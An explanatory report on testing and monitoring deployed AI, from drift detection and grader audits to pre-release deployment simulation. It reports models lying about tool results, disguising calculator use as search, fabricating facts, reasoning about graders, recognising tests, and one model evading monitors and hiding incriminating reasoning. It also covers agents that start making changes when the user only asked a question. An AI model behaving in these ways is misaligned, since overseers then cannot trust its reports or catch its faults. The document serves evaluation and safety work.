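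A test has to measure both what the system tells people and what they do afterwards. If Bean and colleagues had graded only the conversations, they would have found a relevant condition in about two thirds of them and missed the larger loss that followed.

### Treating the domain as part of the claim

No developer can test every setting, so a score should come with a statement of what it covers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain of use is part of the claim itself. For example, a car's record of safe driving in dry weather on wide city streets is evidence that it is safe in those conditions, but not that it is safe in general.

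In California's reports on self-driving cars, companies stated how often a test car's automated driving was disengaged and how many miles the cars drove. People have used these figures to compare companies, but the comparisons can mislead because each company chose its own vehicles and routes. A company could have fewer disengagements per mile because its software was better or because its roads were easier.

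Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that a developer would write before interpreting deployment data. It specifies the ability in question, the number of opportunities to fail, the domain, how failures get into the record, and who can check the analysis. The last item matters because the operator often has both the best data and an interest in the result. Waymo's crash comparison, for example, depended on the company's own mileage records. Lin and colleagues have not tested whether the contract leads to better decisions.

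Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require similar limits, covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. They add that a successful trial is evidence only for the combination of model, people and working practices it tested. The first Nairobi study, for example, tested an AI tool combined with coaching, so a clinic that buys the tool without the coaching cannot count on the same benefit.

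A claim limited to the conditions tested can still be useful, even though every new setting differs from the old one in some way. A buyer doesn't have to reject a system for every difference, because some plainly don't matter and others are easy to test. The study of breathing problems, for example, limits its findings to the prompts, settings, interfaces and period it tested, so a clinic that uses a different interface can see that it needs to run its own check.

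The shop could replace "91.5% accurate" with a fuller claim: "In March, staff checked version 12 on 2,000 randomly chosen requests from our customers. All the requests were in English, nine in ten were routine, and 91.5% of the answers were correct." If the other retailer's customers write in Spanish and ask mostly about warranties, that retailer then knows what to test before buying.

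## Can monitoring detect a shift in time?

Suppose the other retailer tests the assistant on its own customers, likes the results and buys it. The retailer's products, rules and customers will keep changing, so the test results will go out of date. Monitoring can catch many of these changes within days. But if the right answers change while customers ask the same questions, the retailer can find out only by comparing the assistant's answers with correct ones, and the correct answers often arrive late or not at all.

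### What a monitor can watch

The original shop has the same problem. For every conversation, it can immediately track the customer's requests, the assistant's answers and the assistant's confidence in them. To track the error rate, it also needs correct answers, either from staff who check a sample or from later events such as a refund dispute. Complaints are another warning sign, with the gaps described earlier.

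Watching inputs is a good way to notice that a system is getting the wrong kind of data, such as a knee X-ray sent to a program for chest X-rays. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a stream of 100 chest X-rays a day in which the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. Their monitor detected the rise within two days.

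Hospitals can also compare a system's output with other models' output. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a real-time monitor that uses a group of models to check a tool that detects bleeding in the brain.

### Comparing recent requests with a reference sample

To test whether requests have changed, the shop needs a reference sample, such as 500 requests from a month when the assistant worked well. Text is hard to compare directly, so a program scores each request on each of ten topics. It then scores 500 of today's requests the same way.

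For each topic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at every possible score z and calculates what share of each sample scored z or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_reference(z) − F_today(z)|

The shop tests ten topics, so it divides the 5% significance level by ten to limit false alarms. For two samples of 500, D then has to exceed about 0.11 to raise an alarm. If 60% of the reference requests scored 0.2 or less for refunds and only 45% of today's do, the gap is 0.15 and the monitor raises an alarm.

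*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several versions of this test on small images altered in various ways. The best version used the image classifier's outputs as the scores. With 200 new images, it detected 83% of large shifts, 42% of medium ones and 18% of small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected all large shifts but only 54% of small ones.

Some popular tests are unsuitable for small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. One was the population stability index, which sorts the values of a variable into ten bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. If the reference sample is large, chance alone gives this index an average value of about 9 divided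 by the number of records per day. With 50 records that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2, and Singh's data had 14 variables that could each cross that level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size.

### Why a detected change may be harmless

Very large samples can trigger alarms over harmless changes. If the shop compared 50,000 requests with another 50,000, a gap of about 0.011 would set off an alarm, and a sale could easily cause a gap that size without making the assistant any less accurate.

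*Failing Loudly* includes two harmless shifts. In the first, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The second was in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images. Staff who get many alarms over harmless shifts may start to ignore the alarms.

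Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful without much grading. After an alarm, the shop trains a second program to tell new requests from old ones, and staff grade the assistant's answers to the requests this program rates as most distinctively new. If the assistant handles even those well, the shift is probably harmless. In their experiments, the check needed correct answers for only 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 of the new examples. A poor result calls for grading a random sample as well, because accuracy on the most unusual requests doesn't estimate overall accuracy.

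### Tracking errors over time

If staff check 500 random conversations a day, the shop can monitor errors directly. Its normal error rate is 8.5%, and chance moves the daily figure by about 1.25 percentage points (one standard deviation). A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day. If e is today's error rate in per cent, then

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + e − 8.5 − 0.6)

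The 0.6 is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. The shop raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, say 5. Suppose staff find error rates of 9%, 11%, 10.5% and 11.5% on four successive days. S is then 0, 1.9, 3.3 and 5.7 on those days, so the shop raises the alarm on the fourth. No single day's error rate was more than three standard deviations above normal.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table shows averages for the shop, from standard approximations.

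| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 9.75% | Days to detect a rise to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 118 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.0 | 336 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 6.2 | 930 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

Even a fast alarm comes after many customers have received a wrong answer. At the middle threshold, a rise to 11% would produce about 4,200 extra wrong answers before the alarm went off.

*AIM-CU*, a program for monitoring clinical AI, can do this calculation for a developer. It takes an acceptable false-alarm rate and returns the detector's settings and expected delay. But a threshold that suits one group of users may not suit another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM to watch for growing gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the set of simulated patients than on the disease, so a threshold tuned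 on one set did not carry over to the next.

### Why input monitoring cannot see a pure conditional shift

After the shop cut its refund period, customers sent the same requests as before and the assistant still answered "30 days". An input monitor applies a fixed rule to a batch of requests to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the probability of an alarm depends only on P(x), the distribution of requests. If P(x) has not changed, that probability is the same as it was before the policy changed.

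Monitoring the assistant's answers or confidence doesn't help either. The assistant produces both from the request, so if neither the assistant nor the mix of requests has changed, it gives the same answers with the same confidence. The CUSUM would raise an alarm on the first day, because the error rate would jump from 8.5% to about 17%, but only if the staff who check the answers know the new refund rule.

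Experiments are consistent with the proof. Nguyen and colleagues changed the right answers in ten datasets without changing the inputs. On nine of them, their detector's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value, while the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) relabelled fraudulent payments as honest until the recorded fraud rate had dropped from 3.6% to 0.2%. A monitor that combined several indirect signals failed to detect the change in all five periods tested.

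Researchers constructed these shifts to leave the inputs unchanged, but real shifts often change them. For example, customers who are refused a refund may write in to ask why, which changes the mix of requests. Label shift also usually changes the inputs, since a clinic with more flu patients sees more fevers. An input monitor may therefore catch a conditional shift through its side effects, but the absence of an alert is not evidence that the right answers are still the same.

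### The cost of late or missing answers

The table above assumes that staff check conversations on the same day. If the shop has to wait three weeks to learn whether an answer about refunds was correct, every delay grows by three weeks. At an error rate of 11%, that adds 26,000 extra wrong answers.

Sometimes the correct answer never becomes known. The shop learns that it gave a customer the wrong refund deadline only if that customer tries to return something, so the evidence it eventually gets comes from an unrepresentative group. In health care, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that correct labels are slow and expensive to obtain. It discusses substitutes such as rules of thumb or the output of other models, which introduce their own errors.

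### Corrections and what they assume

Reweighting gives old examples more or less influence so that together they match the new mix. For covariate shift, the weight of each example is

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x)

After unusual requests rose from a tenth of the shop's traffic to half, the shop could reweight its old test, giving each unusual item a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each routine item a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. It could then use the weighted items to estimate the new accuracy or set a new confidence threshold. This assumes that the right answer to each request hasn't changed and that the old test included every kind of request customers now send. The estimates are also less precise, because 500 items weighted this way are only as informative as 180 unweighted ones.

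For label shift, developers can estimate the new frequencies without any correct answers, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) explains. In the flu example, 80% of flu patients and 10% of others had a fever and a cough. If 31% of this week's patients have those symptoms, the share q with flu satisfies

0.31 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

so q is 30%. The method assumes that flu still causes the same symptoms. If a new strain gave a fever and a cough to only half of its patients, the true share would be 52.5%, and the clinic would still calculate 30%.

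Recalibration uses newly checked cases to correct the model's confidence, or the threshold above which it answers. It can correct for a conditional shift if the checked cases resemble future ones. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a CUSUM to detect when predicted probabilities no longer match events. This method requires the predictions and outcomes but no access to the model's internals.

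A system can also refuse uncertain cases and pass them to a person. This assumes that the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The shop's assistant would still give "30 days" with the same confidence as before, so a stricter confidence threshold might block many correct answers and let that wrong one through.

Retraining assumes that recent examples are correctly labeled, numerous enough to learn from and representative of what comes next. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe detectors with two levels. The system starts storing new examples at the warning level and retrains on them at the higher level. They also point out that old patterns can return, as Christmas shopping does every year, so a model that has forgotten them may have to learn them again.

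Constant retraining can interfere with monitoring. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), models adapted to a shift so quickly that their errors disappeared before a detector on a cautious setting could accumulate enough of them to trigger an alarm. The detector raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of runs. A more sensitive setting caught the larger shifts but raised too many false alarms when the data were noisy.

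### A test of answering only when confident

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these corrections in *Available Guardrails*, using models that identify what a customer wants. The models were selective predictors, which answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold. The goal was a precision of at least 90%, where precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. Coverage is the share of all requests that the model answers.

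They set the threshold on data in which about 6% of requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the models' categories. They then raised that share to 30%. In a separate test, they turned a fraction of confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests, which is a conditional shift.

| Shift | Correction | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | None | 75.3% | not given |
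| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the exact proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional | New threshold from fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional | New threshold from fresh labels | none | 0% |

Without a correction, about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Exact reweighting restored the precision, but the models then refused 54.5% of requests. Only 30% were out of scope, so at least 24.5% of all requests were in scope but refused. Exact reweighting also requires the true share of out-of-scope requests, which operators rarely know. With estimated proportions, the models answered many more requests but missed the 90% goal.

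Reweighting could not correct the conditional shift, since the requests were the same as before. Fresh labels worked at a severity of 5%, but the models then refused nearly half of all requests. At 10%, no threshold met the standard of proof, so the models stopped answering. Meeting that standard takes a lot of data even in normal conditions. Priye and colleagues calculate that if 5% of a model's answers are wrong, 179 answers must be checked for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that precision is at least 90%. Showing this for 50 groups of customers at once takes 450 checked answers from each group.

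They also tested a monitor that checked two signals at 40 points in time and obtained the correct answer for 5% of requests. It detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe is one request, the monitor had correct answers for about 100 requests, and the shift would have added only two or three errors among them. Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among 80 checks made such a small difference even harder to detect.

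In nearly nine cases out of ten, the model would have kept answering with its old threshold, and up to 50 of the 2,000 customers would have received an extra wrong answer. An alarm at the end would not have helped them, because monitoring can shorten a fault but can't guarantee the precision of answers already given. The shop therefore needs a record of the answer each customer received, so that it can write to those who heard "30 days". It also needs a check before any action it can't undo.

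Some monitors are designed to catch errors before an answer is complete. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to a language model's output as the model writes it. One of its detectors raised the alarm an average of 12 tokens (words or parts of words) after false content began, which may be soon enough to stop the answer.

### When another model does the grading

Many questions put to a language model have no single correct answer, so developers often have a second model grade the responses. If the average grade falls, the product may have got worse or the grader may have changed. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) ask who audits the grader in such cases.

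*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a partial answer with a monitor that detects changes in the grader. Li set aside 200 answers that people had already rated and had the current grader rescore one after every few new answers. A change in the product cannot affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, after a median of about 500 new answers.

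Stricter grading instructions were a harder test because they lowered the scores, making the product look worse. On the first dataset, the monitor attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. The number of old answers mattered a great deal. In a test with an artificially harsh grader, only 50 old answers and less frequent rescoring, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Li also tried what the paper calls the industry default, which retests the most recent scores at the 5% level after each new one. It raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

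Regrading old answers can show that the grader has changed, but not whether an unchanged grader can handle new kinds of input. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that models grading the harmfulness of answers could do little better than chance when the attacks, the models or the type of content changed. Attackers write their prompts to cause trouble, so graders may be more reliable on ordinary customer service, but a developer can't assume this.

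The shop can correct for a grader's known mistakes if those mistakes stay the same. Suppose the grader flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. When 10% of answers are wrong, it flags 12.5% of all answers, and 64% of those flags are correct. If the true error rate rises to 30%, it flags 27.5%. The arithmetic from the flu example then gives the right error rate:

0.275 = 0.8q + 0.05(1 − q), so q = 30%

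But if the shop assumes that 64% of flags are still correct, and that unflagged answers are wrong as rarely as before, it will estimate only 19%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against this second kind of correction when the mix of right and wrong answers may have changed. Both corrections fail if new requests make the grader less accurate.

Fresh human checks remove that assumption. If the grader marks 6% of all conversations as wrong, and staff find 3 percentage points more errors than the grader in a random sample, the corrected estimate is 9%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a monitor on this principle. In each round, it used one question with a known answer and 15 that only another model had labelled. They gave a small language model harder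 questions from round 200 onwards, and its average error passed the permitted limit at round 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about round 500, compared with 530 when it used only the known answers. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at round 450, about 2,700 questions after the small model's average error passed the limit.

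## Can behaviour in use be forecast before release?

A monitor can detect a problem only after users have started to receive bad answers. Developers would rather know before release how often a new version will misbehave. For fairly common faults, they can get a useful estimate by having the new version answer messages that users sent to the old one. But some of these estimates have been badly wrong, and failures that occur once in millions of answers require other methods.

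### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls this approach deployment simulation. Suppose the shop wants to forecast how often a new version of its assistant will promise a refund that the rules don't allow. It would take these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of customer messages from recent conversations with the current version, and remove names and other identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
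3. Have the new version write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
4. Search the answers for new kinds of fault, and add any that matter to the list of known ones.
5. Have a language model grade every answer for each fault on the list. The share of answers with a fault is the forecast.
6. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. After the release, grade a sample of real answers in the same way and compare the rates.

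The people in these conversations are real, unlike Nubank's simulated customers. But they cannot react to the new answer, so the simulation covers only one reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

### Results from four GPT-5 models

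Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. A language model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

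The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which cover nine of the 20 categories and consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

They first tested whether each method could predict if a fault would become more or less common, especially where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 such cases that the difficult prompts also covered, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the prompts seven times (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with a change that large.

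When the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the five cases that account for the difference concerned extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction. When the rate changed by less than 1.5 times, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the combined totals, 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the prompts, are a better guide to what it can expect.

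The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows two of the best and two of the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

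| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Anyone who relied on it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

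### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Overall, the simulation did no better than the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. For a forecast p and an observed rate r, the score is

loss = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss means a better forecast. Errors on common faults tend to raise the loss more than errors on rare ones, so the poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out the success in forecasting lies about tools.

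The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This difference is partly inevitable, because assuming no change works well when little changes.

Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts on a public register on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. The table gives p-values for each stage. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

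| Stage | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The later stages provide the evidence that simulation estimates rates better than difficult prompts do. Williams and colleagues say the final result does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

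### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test environment?

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the test environment differs from real use. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is its simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, which is the forecast.
- B is its simulated rate on conversations from its own deployment.
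- C is its real rate in use.

The error in the forecast is then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B come from the same model in the same test environment, so A/B measures the effect of changed conversations. B and C come from the same deployment, so B/C measures the effect of the test environment.

Changed conversations alone would have put the forecast off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the test environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. It also accounted for most of the error in most of the other categories with large errors. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate answers, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since addressed this difference. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If changed conversations double a forecast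 and the test environment halves it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They can also look for the problem before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.4. The rates differed enough for the company to call the method "still experimental" and warn of sometimes significant biases. For example, it thinks that removing personal details from conversations may have caused the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

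Developers can reduce the other error by using the most recent conversations. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time.

### New tools, new uses and new faults

The small error from changed conversations shows that people used each GPT-5 model in much the same way as the last, but forecasts might not hold up if a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't. If the shop's next assistant could send refunds straight to a customer's bank account, the old conversations would contain no attempts to trick it into sending money to the wrong account, because the old assistant could not send money. Replaying a million of those conversations would reveal little about how the new assistant handles such attempts. Williams and colleagues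 warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a major change in what a model can do.

Old conversations can still reveal a new fault if the new model shows it when answering familiar requests. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later audited a simulation of that release and found that such an audit would have exposed the behaviour in advance. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the evidence that the audit works comes from a single, fairly common fault.

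Researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculate that this probably rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 3 answers per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The calculation assumes that the audit would detect any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

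### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use. This may happen because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

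Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for statements that it was in an alignment test. Finally, they searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

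| Sign of evaluation awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within 2.6 times the real one. In traditional tests, the detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

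These results are good evidence that replayed conversations avoid the obvious signs of a test. But the detector shows only what a model can recognise when asked, and the other two measures miss anything the model does not write down. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's and might detect that the earlier answers do not sound like its own.

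### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Williams and colleagues, like Nubank, simulated the tools so that the unreleased agent could not affect live systems. A language model wrote the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to agents running GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the final stage of each.

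The researchers gave the simulator the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of each task and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different or stronger judge might still spot the difference.

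When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in simulation, it misbehaved at rates close to those in real use. This supports using the simulation to measure a known model, but it does not test the forecast for GPT-5.5. The forecast was that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor, such as starting to make changes when the user had only asked a question.

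The monitor that grades these tasks may underrate new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI took tasks that the monitor had rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4 and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3. At the time, OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many of these cases.

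OpenAI later ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed, although OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

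### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers, who cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final answers to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, significantly better than chance.

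*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to tell whether a fault's rate will double. The data reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. However, errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents than for the rest. WildChat has few such conversations. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

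Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the chain of thought, a grader can hardly tell that a model had doubts it left out of its answer.

WildChat also lets researchers compare companies, and Sheahan and Carroll used it to rank 15 models from four of them. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misalignment in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat ranking may reflect serious misalignment, or that ordinary faults may drive both rankings. Their grader was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models.

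### Extrapolating to rare failures

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million answers would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million answers, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones. Ruling it out directly would take about 30 million simulated answers, by the 3/n bound.

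In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it will be harmful. This gives more information about each query than recording only whether one answer was harmful. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions

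−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ c + d ln n

where c and d are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate these from the ten riskiest test queries and extend the line to larger n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln Q then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and it should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

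| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test that sampled many complete answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

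The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and that the test set is large enough to show how the extremes behave. Ten queries determine the line, so an unlucky sample can shift the forecast a long way. The researchers checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as were in the test, while a popular service may receive a million times as many.

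### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Another approach makes harmful answers more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by changing its internal activations as it writes. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This is importance sampling. For k answers, the estimated probability of harm is

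(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original would probably contain none. In experiments on small open models, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing required.

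The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original gives a second harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. A sample of 500 would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be half the true risk. If the answer did appear, its weight would be 100 and the estimate would jump to about 20%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Angell and colleagues reduce it by blending the unsafe version with the original. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and a grader that reliably recognises harm.

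An accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a second model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the wording most likely to produce one.

They therefore estimated the risk for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to forecast the highest risk among the rest. The forecast was close, but the split was random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both parts. As with the overlapping recordings in the mine study, this overlap makes the test easier than forecasting the risk of new requests.

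### Other methods and their assumptions

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also uses a second model that fails more often, but extrapolates a trend from that model to predict the original model's failures. This worked for a small Qwen model and a version of it with refusals disabled. The trend is only an observed pattern, so it may not hold for other models or faults.

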